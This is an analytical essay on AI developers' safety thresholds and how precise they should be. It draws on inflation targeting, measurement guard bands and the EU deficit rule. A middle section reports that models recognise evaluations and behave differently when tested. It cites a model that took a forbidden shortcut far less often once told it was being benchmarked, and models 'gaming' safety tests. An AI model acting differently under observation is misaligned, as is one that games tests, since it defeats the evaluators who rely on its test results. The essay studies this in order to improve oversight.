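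Version 2 also removed persuasion as a category, which OpenAI said it would handle through its usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI had already rated GPT-4o as medium for persuasion, one tier below the level that would have blocked its release. Removing a category where models were approaching the limit looks like erosion, although OpenAI argued that the framework should focus on more severe harms.

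Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The same version of Google's framework extended its safety reviews to some models it used only internally. The previous version, from February 2025, had added recommended security levels for each threshold. These changes mostly made the framework stricter, but Google had also begun to make its safeguards conditional on what other companies did.

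By 2025, all three companies had a clause of this kind:

| Policy | How rivals' behaviour affects the company's promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | It could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | It could lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection |
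| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its use of the recommended safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or if all relevant rivals can make a strong case for safety |

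Anthropic widened its exception with each revision, until it became the normal case. To use the 2024 version, the company would still have had to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. That version also applied only if a rival reached a threshold first or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can now be the first to reach one.

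The current promises to delay do not cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic used that situation to justify version 3. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better than its own and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost. It does not promise to delay a model to do so. This could gradually raise standards, but only if at least one company adopts a better safeguard first.

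### Who may change a threshold

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's independent trust. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes recent changes to the policy, including new wording for two thresholds.

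These rules make changes visible, but outsiders have no chance to object in advance because the policy doesn't require a notice period or public consultation. Staff saw drafts close to version 3 at least three months before the public saw it. Canada, by contrast, reviews its inflation target on a known schedule and consults the public. Anthropic's process is not quick, since Karnofsky spent a year on version 3, but the delay was internal.

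External reviewers examine Anthropic's risk reports but not changes to its thresholds. A review is required only if the company concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The independent trust can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the research threshold shows what an outside review can achieve. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. A separate outside review checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, so the company will pass if it lowers a threshold through the correct procedure.

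### Whether a precise line would have held

Anthropic's history suggests that the difficulty of implementing safeguards mattered more than the vagueness of the thresholds. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had two weapons thresholds, one for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training and one for models that could "substantially uplift" a state's weapons programme. Both were about equally vague. The company could implement the safeguards for the lower threshold, and it activated them when it was still unsure whether a model had crossed that threshold. It did not think it could achieve the security it expected the higher threshold to require, and it withdrew its promise of that security before it had declared that any model had crossed the threshold.

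Karnofsky believed that a long pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake even if a model had clearly crossed one of the higher thresholds, so a precise test score would not have changed his mind. Anthropic also relaxed its three-month testing interval and dropped its sixfold buffer within about a year, even though these rules were more exact. But they were rules about testing, and changing them did little to reduce trust in the company.

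Imprecise thresholds weakened the case for joint action. Anthropic had hoped that governments and rivals would take notice when a model crossed a threshold, but that did not happen. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise slowly without setting off an alarm. A published score might have provided that alarm, but experts can disagree about what even an exact score means. Models had already passed most of the quick biology tests, and governments had not responded as Anthropic hoped.

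Karnofsky had predicted that no leading company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like these. Six months later, in August 2026, OpenAI partly halted its work on Astra, even though its threshold was a verbal description and the evidence was uncertain. This was only a partial test of the prediction, because OpenAI had to give up far less than it would have in the years-long pause Karnofsky had in mind.

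Anthropic would probably have abandoned a precise threshold too if keeping it had meant stopping development for years while rivals continued. But it would have found it harder to do so early. Because its thresholds were vague, Anthropic could judge for itself how close its models were, and it could withdraw its promise to stop before outsiders knew whether the models had reached them. If it had published a test and a score, outsiders could have tracked how close the models were.

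## Measurement error and how wide a safety margin should be

Even a published test gives only an estimate of what a model can do. The same model might score 57 one day and 63 the next, because its answers vary and any test samples only some of the tasks that matter. A developer that has promised to act at 60 therefore needs a rule for results close to 60. People often call the interval around such a threshold a "band", but the word covers two arrangements with opposite effects on safety.

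### Margins and zones of discretion

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60. One developer treats every model that scores above 50 as if it had reached 60. This 10-point safety margin makes the developer act early. Another developer announces that it will decide case by case when a model scores between 50 and 60.

A model that scores 55 gets stronger safeguards at the first company. At the second, managers decide whether to add them, and they will be certain of the cost but unsure of the danger. If they wait for clear evidence, they may not act until the model's score is well above 60. Widening the margin makes the first company more cautious, while widening the zone of discretion lets the second company postpone action on more models.

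OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces JCGM 106, a guide by a joint committee of international measurement bodies. The guide explains how to decide whether a product meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. In one of its examples, waste water may contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. A cautious inspector might approve only samples that measure below 9. The gap between the legal limit and the inspector's limit is called a guard band, and the practice is called guarded acceptance.

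Police who enforce speed limits do the reverse, which the guide calls guarded rejection. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a typical error of 2%, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. Without a guard band, a decision about something that measures exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being wrong. Adding one reduces one kind of wrong decision but increases the other.

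A developer that demands proof of danger before it adds safeguards gives its model the benefit of the doubt, as speed enforcement does for drivers. Anthropic took a more cautious approach with Claude Opus 4, closer to how waste water is regulated. In the "zone of ambiguity", the evidence about its models was enough to justify safeguards by that cautious standard, but persuading governments required something closer to the proof needed for a speeding ticket.

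### A formula for the trigger

A developer that wants guarded acceptance can calculate the score at which it should act:

trigger = danger level − expected growth before the next test − z × standard error

The growth term is there because a model, or its successor, may improve before anyone tests it again. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a test result. The value of z depends on how often the developer is willing to miss a crossing. If random errors follow a normal distribution, z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a miss and 2.33 for a 1% chance.

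Here is an invented example. The danger level is 60, the developer expects growth of 5 points before the next test, the standard error is 4 points, and the accepted chance of a missed crossing is 5%:

trigger = 60 − 5 − 1.645 × 4 = 48.4

A model whose true score is 55 today will reach 60 just as the next test is due. If the trigger is a measured score of 48.4, the developer will miss this model 5% of the time, compared with 89% if the trigger is 60.

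This protection also causes false alarms. A model whose true score is 45 has about a 20% chance of scoring above 48.4 and setting off the trigger, even though its true score will reach only 50 by the next test. The table shows how the trigger and the false alarms change with the accepted chance of a miss.

| Accepted chance of a missed crossing | Trigger | Chance that a model with a true score of 45 sets it off |
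|---|---|---|
| 50% (growth term only) | 55.0 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 49.9 | 11% |
| 5% | 48.4 | 20% |
| 1% | 45.7 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 42.6 | 72% |

Central banks face a different trade-off with inflation bands, because a wide band is easy to stay inside but gives people little information. With a wide safety margin, people still know exactly when the developer will act, but the developer will sometimes act unnecessarily.

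No formula can choose the accepted chance of a miss. The guide leaves such choices to business or policy because they depend on the losses from each kind of mistake. The ratio of those losses matters here, as it does when a company decides whether to declare a crossing. If the loss from a missed crossing would be 1,000 times the cost of the precautions, and testers know nothing about the model except its score, the accepted chance of a miss should be 0.1%, and nearly three-quarters of tests on the model at 45 would set off the trigger. A company that counts only its own losses will choose a narrower margin than the public would, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

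### How testing affects the margin

More testing can reduce false alarms without increasing missed crossings. If the developer runs the test three times and averages the results, the standard error falls from 4 points to 2.3. The developer can then raise the trigger to 51.2 while keeping the chance of a miss at 5%, and the model at 45 sets it off only about 0.4% of the time. This works only if the errors in the three runs are independent. If the test's tasks are unrepresentative, running it again repeats the same error.

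How the developer combines the runs also affects the error rates. Suppose it runs the test three times but reports only the lowest score. The lowest of three results is on average about 0.85 standard errors below the true score, or 3.4 points in this example. With the trigger still at 48.4, the chance of missing the model at 55 rises from 5% to 14%. The reported score would be a real result, but an outsider who saw only that score could not detect the shift. Reporting only the highest score would shift the result upward instead, and the model at 45 would set off the trigger 48% of the time. A threshold therefore needs to specify the number of runs and how to combine them.

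The developer also has to estimate the standard error, which is hard from a few runs. In another of the guide's examples, a laboratory that screens animals for a banned steroid estimates its error from ten samples, so to be 95% sure it multiplies that error by 1.83 instead of 1.645. A developer that estimated its standard error from three runs would have to multiply by 2.92, which would lower the trigger for a single result from 48.4 to 43.3.

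A bigger problem for AI is that nobody knows the danger level exactly. If experts' best estimate is 60, with a standard error of 6 points, the combined standard error is √(4² + 6²), or 7.2 points, and the trigger falls to 43.1. In the mercury example, regulators have fixed the limit by law, so only the measurement is uncertain. An AI developer is uncertain about both the limit and the measurement, and better tests of the model will not reveal how much ability is dangerous.

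### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a numerical safety margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the level it was worried about.

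Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The tests should then trigger at 100. A model with 99 units would narrowly pass, and the next test would be due at 396 units. That test would trigger while the model was still about a third below the danger level.

The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval for this to work. The formula's expected growth between tests, a factor of four, used up most of the buffer and left a factor of about 1.5 as the allowance for error. That allowance also had to cover any training that continued during the tests.

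Test scores are not measured in units of compute, so Anthropic had to create the buffer indirectly, by making its test thresholds easy to reach. In the autonomy tests, a model needed to pass only half of the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeded 7% of the time would pass a task about half the time. These choices were cautious, but Anthropic could find out whether they gave a sixfold buffer in compute only by studying how scores rose with compute.

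If a model triggered a test before stronger security was ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and examine the model. It could then conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one, update the policy and continue. This was a reasonable way to correct a bad test, but it also let the company reconsider how wide the margin should be when a model was already inside it, so the company could have ended up applying the margin at its own discretion.

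The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be, though it still hoped to have one eventually. The new version called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. It kept the fourfold increase in effective compute as a reason to test again, so models could grow as much as before between tests, but with no fixed allowance for that growth.

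Engineers who know little about their measurement error normally widen the safety margin. Anthropic was right that it had little evidence for a sixfold margin, but it could have kept sixfold as a minimum while it looked for a better figure. Outsiders could then have asked whether Anthropic kept to that minimum for each new model.

A fixed testing schedule also allows more growth between tests when progress speeds up. At the ninefold yearly growth in the example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, with extra updates for significantly more capable models. If the pace doubled, a model would use up the old buffer in about five months, so a six-month gap between reports would be too long even with perfect tests.

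### Errors that push results in one direction

The z × standard error term covers random errors, which raise a score as often as they lower it, but not systematic errors, which usually push the score the same way. The JCGM guide assumes that testers have already corrected for all the significant systematic errors they know about.

Such errors can easily make a margin too narrow. If the tests in the invented example understate every model's ability by 5 points, the chance of missing the model at 55 rises from 5% to 35%. It rises to 70% if the developer has averaged three runs and raised its trigger to 51.2. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove the 5-point bias, and the developer has used the extra precision to justify a narrower margin.

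Weak elicitation, which means failing to get the best performance a model is capable of, is one source of this error. Testers will underestimate a model if they give it poor instructions, leave out useful tools, or use a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic recognised in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper limit on a model's abilities, so its policy counted what a model could do after further improvements costing up to 1% as much as its training.

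Much of the improvement can come from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2025, found that scaffolding was still a key factor in performance, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Users may therefore get more out of the same model next year than testers did this year. The growth term should include these gains, especially for models that anyone can download, which the developer cannot take back.

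**Saturation** occurs when models score so well on a test that their scores no longer show which is more capable. If two models both answer 98 of 100 questions correctly, one may be far more capable than the other. The standard error is misleading here because it shrinks near the top of the scale, where scores reveal least about how capable a model is. On a test of 100 questions, it is about 5 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right, but only 1.4 points for one that gets 98% right.

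Tests of scientific knowledge are especially likely to saturate. techUK reports that AISI found models' knowledge of chemistry and biology to be well beyond PhD level, so questions that are hard for a PhD student may no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic had this problem when its models passed most of its quick biology tests. A model with a perfect score could be dangerous or harmless, so saturation can cause needless alarms as well as missed threshold crossings. A developer with a saturated test needs a harder one, because a safety margin cannot make up for the missing information.

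The error that arises when a model **recognises a test** may be the hardest of these to correct. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

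A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, so the size of the effect matters more than how often the suspicion arises. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the company's own behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these figures do not show how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

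*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests how large the change can be. Models worked on a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

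The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one task. It also concerns misconduct, whereas most capability thresholds concern what a model can do. To distort a capability test, a model would have to perform badly on purpose, and this experiment did not test for that. The result most directly threatens limits on behaviour, such as xAI's limit on dishonest answers. But in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists two related limitations of its own assessment: models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and they may have stronger hidden abilities.

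The experiment also shows why a correction can go out of date. For Fable 5.1, the rate of shortcuts was almost the same with and without the warning, so a tester would have seen little reason to adjust the results. For Fable 5.2, the rate was about five times higher without the warning than with it. The ability to recognise tests is also spreading quickly. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

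Developers can allow for these errors if they can estimate them. A tester might run the same test with weak and strong scaffolding, or with and without clues that it is a test, and subtract the difference:

trigger = danger level − expected growth − estimated understatement − z × standard error

If tests in the invented example understate ability by about 5 points, and that estimate is typically off by 3 points, the combined standard error is 5 and the trigger falls to 41.8. A developer with no estimate of the understatement can still choose a wide margin, but cannot justify a figure such as 5% for the chance of missing a crossing.

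### Proposals for setting the width

The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin but, like other current rules, lets the developer decide how wide it should be. Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds around only one term in the formula, expected growth.

In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that the higher safety levels need a larger buffer than Anthropic's original sixfold one. Until better tests existed, developers would put a model in a stricter category even when they estimated its risk to be below the usual threshold. Kasirzadeh also suggested making developers financially responsible for how accurately they classify their models. This would counter the incentive to choose a narrow margin, because failing to notice that a model had crossed a threshold would cost the company more.

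Kasirzadeh doesn't specify the size of the larger buffer. She also warns that several models could be dangerous together even if each is below the threshold on its own. A margin based on tests of single models would cover that danger only by chance.

Testing more often is an alternative to a wider margin. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that more dangerous models might need tests after every doubling of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, that would leave a factor of three for error instead of 1.5. But testing more often could make the tests worse, as the company found with its three-month schedule.

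A developer can save effort by testing in two stages. In the invented example, it could start with one quick test with a trigger of 45.7, which would miss the model at 55 only 1% of the time. Any model that set off this early warning would get three new runs, with a trigger of 51.2 for their average. The model at 45 would need the extra runs 43% of the time, but would face unnecessary safeguards or a halt only about 0.2% of the time. The chance of missing the model at 55 would be about 6%, close to the original 5%. The early warning can have a wide margin because a false alarm leads only to a few more tests.

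Testing laboratories in other industries face the same choices. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from UKAS, the body that accredits British laboratories, includes worked examples in which a laboratory approves an item only if the chance of wrongly approving it is below a stated maximum. AI developers could similarly publish their danger level, expected growth, standard error and accepted chance of a miss before they test a model. Experts could then challenge the technical estimates, and a regulator could set the accepted chance of a miss, because the public would bear most of the harm.

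## Where the comparison with inflation targeting holds and where it fails

A central bank and an AI developer both announce a level in advance and promise to act on it. Both may later want to relax the promise, because keeping it reduces economic output in the bank's case and revenue in the developer's. Both also work with noisy information, and outsiders judge them by what they do after each miss, but these last two similarities are weaker than they look.

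A central bank knows fairly accurately what inflation was last month but cannot steer it precisely, so a tolerance band allows for shocks the bank could not prevent. An AI developer decides for itself whether to release a model, but does not know exactly how capable the model is. If it releases a model above its threshold, it can blame a faulty test, but nothing outside the company forced the release. The usual monetary argument for a band therefore gives a developer little reason to adopt one, though testing errors are a reason to add a safety margin.

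Outsiders also need longer to judge an AI developer's commitment than a central bank's. Inflation figures come out every month, while models seldom cross a major threshold. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic, and an opportunistic developer keeps an inconvenient promise half the time. After one kept promise, the chance that the developer is committed rises from 50% to 67%, and after five it reaches 97%. If the developer's only promise concerns a threshold that models cross once a year, outsiders need five years to see it kept five times. Early-warning thresholds would give outsiders more evidence, provided that honouring them is inconvenient enough to tempt an opportunistic developer not to.

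### A limit with only one wrong side

Inflation can be too high or too low, so a 2% target has a danger on each side. New Zealand's 2002 agreement allowed high inflation in one year and low inflation in the next to average out at the target, but a weak AI model one year does not offset a dangerous one the next.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and the developer announces a tolerance band of 55 to 65. The band permits a model that scores 63, which is dangerous by the developer's own standard, so the limit is in effect 65. A score of 57 needs no tolerance because it is already below the danger point. Since only scores that are too high are a problem, there is strong reason to prefer a single threshold with a margin below it to a symmetrical band.

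Too much caution also has drawbacks. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that a developer that falls behind would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reason not to make the safety margin too wide, but it does not make a harmless model a failure in the way that 0% inflation is.

Ehrmann quotes Mishkin's warning that an inflation interval can "take on a life of its own", because people start to care whether inflation is inside it and forget how far it is from the middle. That focus is a distortion for a central bank, but it suits a capability threshold, because outsiders most need to know which side of the line the model is on.

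### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Central banks can tolerate misses partly because they can bring inflation back into the target range, as the Bank of Canada did within two years of the 2022 peak. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or stolen.

Suppose a dangerous model does the same amount of harm every month. The developer would need one month to notice the danger and withdraw a model it hosts, while a downloaded copy would stay in use for five years. Missing the danger would then lead to 60 times as much harm with the downloadable model. If a 3% chance of a missed crossing is acceptable for the hosted model, the acceptable chance for the downloadable one is one-sixtieth of that, or 0.05%. With a standard error of 4 points, the margin formula gives a trigger 5.6 points lower for the downloadable model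 than for the hosted one.

This difference is another reason to prefer a line with a margin to a band, and it suggests the margin should depend on how the developer plans to release the model. A developer may reasonably use more discretion over a model that only a few vetted customers can access.

### Who does the measuring

A central bank cannot hide a miss, because a statistics office publishes the inflation figure. AI developers mostly test their own models.

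A precise threshold loses much of its advantage when developers test their own models. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold of 60 can test less thoroughly, and outsiders will see only a score of 58. A band is no better, because it leaves that discretion over the test in place and adds discretion over how to respond to the result. Who runs the test matters more here than the choice between a point and a band, and a precise threshold becomes much more useful once someone independent runs it.

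Price statistics existed for decades before inflation targets, whereas AI companies announced thresholds before there was an established profession to measure them. Anthropic argues that broad outside review is therefore not yet feasible. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help review organisations to form by committing to work with them, which would show that there is demand.

### Competitors

The Bank of Canada alone sets Canadian interest rates, so if it keeps its promise, Canadians get low inflation whatever the Swedish central bank does. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, which makes a strict promise harder for one developer to keep alone, as Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment showed.

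But competition also gives precise lines a use they don't have in monetary policy. Suppose two developers each promise to halt at 60 as long as the other does. If one reserves judgement between 55 and 65 and then keeps training a model that scores 62, its rival cannot tell whether the agreement still holds. A single line and a shared test would make that clear. So although competition weakens the case for a precise promise made alone, it strengthens the case for one made jointly.

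Companies also copy one another. According to GovAI, 11 others have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first, and many modelled theirs on it. But they have copied the type of document without settling on a common limit, whereas many central banks settled on 2%.

### Degrees and switches

A central bank can match its response to the size of the problem. If it changes its interest rate by 1.5 percentage points for each point of inflation, an error of 0.2 points in its inflation estimate will put the rate off by 0.3 points. Many AI thresholds instead trigger the full response as soon as a model crosses them. If the threshold is a score of 60, the difference between 59 and 61 determines whether a model faces no new restrictions or triggers a halt, even though that difference may be pure chance.

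This is the best reason for wanting an interval, but several precise thresholds can serve the same purpose. A developer might promise extra tests at 50, stronger security at 55 and a halt at 60. An error of two points would usually change nothing, and at worst would put the developer one step too high or too low. Outsiders would still know what it had promised at every score. The method works less well if the last step is much more burdensome than the others, because the developer will be most tempted to avoid that one. Many safeguards can also be adjusted by degrees, such as limits on how many people have access to a model.

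### Whose expectations matter in AI

Expected inflation tends to become actual inflation, but an AI model's score does not fall just because everyone expects its developer to halt at a score of 60. Beliefs about a threshold can reduce the danger only by changing what people do.

The developer's staff are the clearest case where believing a promise helps to make it achievable, much as it does for a central bank. If they expect the company to enforce a threshold, they have a reason to finish the safeguards before a model reaches it. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with this effect. If they expect the company to rewrite the threshold, other work will seem more urgent.

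Rivals are harder to predict. Their reaction might look like this:

rival's pace = a + b × pace the rival expects from the leader

A rival that expects the leader to halt will slow down if b is positive, because it feels less pressure, and speed up if b is negative, because it sees a chance to overtake. In the equations behind the Lyon experiment, the corresponding number is positive and close to 1, so a believed promise helps the central bank. In AI, b could be negative, and a believed promise would then make the race worse. OpenAI's partial halt in August 2026 is one of the few events that could help estimate b.

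If investors expect a halt, they may provide less money, which slows the developer but also makes it more reluctant to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

Governments may act when a company keeps a promise that hurts its business. GovAI argue that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign of serious risk and might have prompted collective action. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway. But a government that trusts companies' promises may see less need for a law.

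The evidence on these beliefs is thin. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after the February 2026 revision, but it infers this from complaints, and people whose trust was unchanged had little reason to complain. A survey about AI like those of inflation forecasters would repeatedly ask the same officials, investors and employees how likely each developer was to act within, say, 30 days of a threshold being crossed. Researchers could then see whether the answers changed when a company revised its policy.

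Even with such a survey, comparing companies would be difficult. Ehrmann cites research by Carare and Stone, who found that countries with weak institutions tend to adopt less clear and less credible inflation targets. If the AI companies least able to keep a promise also chose the vaguest thresholds, vagueness would look harmful even if it had no effect.

### A closer case: the EU's 3% deficit limit

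Inflation data provide little evidence about one-sided limits, but European governments have been subject to one since the 1990s. The Maastricht Treaty limits a country's budget deficit to 3% of GDP and sets no limit on surpluses. The deficit limit is precise, and governments are often tempted to exceed it. The number has little basis in economics. French officials picked it in the early 1980s largely because it was politically convenient.

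Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, studied whether the limit changed what governments did. They used budget figures from 1970 to 2017 for 28 countries that adopted the rule and seven European countries that did not. A simple comparison shows almost no effect, since deficits averaged 2.7% of GDP with the rule and 3.0% without it. But countries that adopted the rule differed from the others in many ways. Caselli and Wingender therefore estimated the probability, p, that a country would adopt the rule in a given year, based on its past deficits, debt, income, trade and politics. They then gave each observation without the rule this weight:

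weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

An observation with a p of 20% counts as a quarter of a normal observation, and one with a p of 80% counts as four. The weighted group is meant to show what the countries with the rule would have done without it.

On this comparison, the rule improved budget balances by an average of 1.5% of GDP and made extreme results rarer. About 20% of observations moved into the range between a deficit of 4.3% of GDP and a surplus of 3.3%, with 86% of these coming from larger deficits and 14% from larger surpluses. At the 5th percentile of budget balances, the deficit was smaller by 3.1% of GDP. At the 95th, the surplus was smaller by 1.2%, but Caselli and Wingender describe the effect on countries with strong budgets as small and not statistically significant.

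The study calls the 3% deficit limit a "magnet", but the interval is 7.6 percentage points wide and includes deficits above 3%, so the study does not show governments stopping just short of the limit. It suggests that a precise limit can restrain even those who break it, which is more useful for AI. For example, a government that would have run a deficit of 8% might run one of 5% instead.

Most of the estimated effect depends on the weighting; the unweighted difference is only 0.3 points. Many countries also adopted the rule as they joined the EU, so the study can't fully separate the rule's effect from that of joining. Caselli and Wingender acknowledge that earlier evidence was mixed and cite a 2006 study by Jürgen von Hagen that found no success in constraining the large member states.

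### What happened to the precise line

The limit is still 3%, but governments have greatly weakened its enforcement. In November 2003, finance ministers refused to take the next enforcement step against Germany and France, and a reform in 2005 made more allowance for the state of the economy. By 2008, according to Caselli and Wingender, only 11 of the 27 members met the treaty's limits on deficits and debt. The European Commission considered fining Spain and Portugal in 2016 but decided against it.

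Current breaches of the EU's 3% deficit limit are large. *Bulgaria the latest addition to the EU’s Excessive Deficit Club* (bne IntelliNews) lists 2025 deficits of 7.9% in Romania, 7.3% in Poland and 5.1% in France, and forecasts that none of the three will return below 3% before 2028. Ten countries are subject to the EU's excessive deficit procedure, but the Commission is taking no further steps against eight of them for now, according to *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (EUbusiness, 2026).

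The exceptions have also grown, each for a reason, while the limit itself has stayed the same. Countries can exceed it by up to 1.5% of GDP for defence spending. This exception has limits, and the EU opened a procedure against Finland because defence did not fully justify its deficit of 4.4% (Cyprus Mail's *EU launches excessive deficit procedure for Finland over fiscal breach*, 2026). But the Commission has since agreed to let countries use the same allowance for some energy spending (Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*).

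No country has yet paid a fine for its deficit (The Brussels Times, *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring*, 2026), but Bulgaria may be the first. On 24 November 2026 the Commission recommended a decision that would trigger a fine of up to 0.02% of Bulgaria's GDP (The Sofia Globe, *Dombrovskis*, 2026). Bulgaria's deficit rose from 3% of GDP in 2024 to 4% in 2025 and will probably reach 5% this year (Li, *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国*, 2026). The fine would be at most about one-hundredth of the amount by which the deficit exceeds the limit, although the EU can repeat it every six months.

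The other governments have to approve the penalty, which takes 55% of the participating states, representing 65% of their population, and the country concerned has no vote (Council of the EU, *Excessive deficit procedure*). Some of the governments voting are over the deficit limit themselves. Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, calls the fine unfair partly because other countries are also failing to reduce their deficits (The Sofia Globe, *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit*, 2026). After years of leniency, the first penalty looks arbitrary to the country that receives it. An AI regulator that ignored the first few breaches of a threshold would face the same complaint.

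The EU also tried a safety margin. Its rules limited the structural deficit, which leaves out the effects of booms and recessions, to 1% of GDP, so that an ordinary recession would not push a country's deficit past 3%. VoxEU's *Stress testing EU fiscal framework* judges that the rules were too lax to prevent the debt crisis that followed. One weakness was that a structural deficit can only be estimated, and Caselli and Wingender warn that the estimates contain large errors and that economists often revise them. A government could be using up the margin without knowing it, or could dispute the estimate.

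A tolerance band did not work much better. From 2011, the EU treated countries as broadly compliant with its rules on structural deficits and spending if they fell short by no more than 0.5% of GDP. The average shortfall among countries that missed these rules then settled near 0.5%, possibly because governments had learned how large a shortfall would be tolerated. Earlier shortfalls had been larger, so the band may have stopped compliance from improving further rather than made it worse. Even the European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, which uses only numerical criteria, counts a deficit of up to 3.5% of GDP as compliant if it lasts only one year.

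Leniency about the deficit limit does little harm each time, because a deficit of 3.1% is hardly worse than one of 2.9% and a government can correct it the following year. Crossing a real danger level in AI could do far more harm, which should make enforcing an AI threshold easier to justify but does not make it more likely.

### Should AI thresholds be compared with inflation targets at all?

A sceptic could argue that inflation targets and AI thresholds are similar only in how they are written. Central banks announce targets mainly to guide expectations, whereas a capability threshold exists to prevent harm. It is like the weight limit on a bridge, which engineers do not set by asking what drivers expect. On this view, safety engineering can settle the form of AI thresholds, and monetary research adds nothing. The monetary evidence is also inconclusive, since Ehrmann found that no type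 of target consistently did best.

The best reply is that an AI developer sets its own limit, measures its own system against it and decides whether to proceed, while the owner of a lorry does not do all of this at a bridge. Caution also costs the developer money. Engineering can help determine how wide a margin should be, but it is little help in predicting whether the developer will respect that margin when doing so becomes expensive. Central banks and EU governments both have long records of living with numerical promises they made themselves. In both cases, officials often kept the number but loosened what it meant, and AI companies have done similar things.

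The sceptic is right that the forecast data don't apply to AI thresholds, which lack the process those data measure. The evidence on how institutions behave still applies. If governments began to set and test AI thresholds themselves, the bridge would become a better comparison than inflation targeting.

| Monetary finding | Does it transfer to AI? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| People discount exact statements that nobody can check (Stein) | Transfers | Developers' private judgements of danger are statements of this kind |
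| The edge of a band disciplines a central bank only if leaving the band has consequences (Mishkin and Westelius) | Transfers | The EU's deficit limit shows the same weakness |
| Officials can weaken a target by reinterpreting it while the number stays the same (New Zealand) | Transfers | AI companies and EU governments have both done this |
| The best rule may be the strictest one that an opportunist would keep (Dovis and Kirpalani) | Transfers with changes | What an opportunist would keep also depends on rivals |
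| A band must be wide enough to allow for shocks (Tetlow) | Transfers with changes | The width should reflect testing error and growth, and the whole margin should be below the danger level |
| Naming one number brings long-term forecasts closer to it (Grosse-Steffen) | Transfers with changes | A named level could help outsiders predict when a developer will act, but the forecast data do not test this |
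| Scheduled reviews may protect a target from changes under pressure (Canada) | Transfers with changes | Five years is too long an interval for AI |
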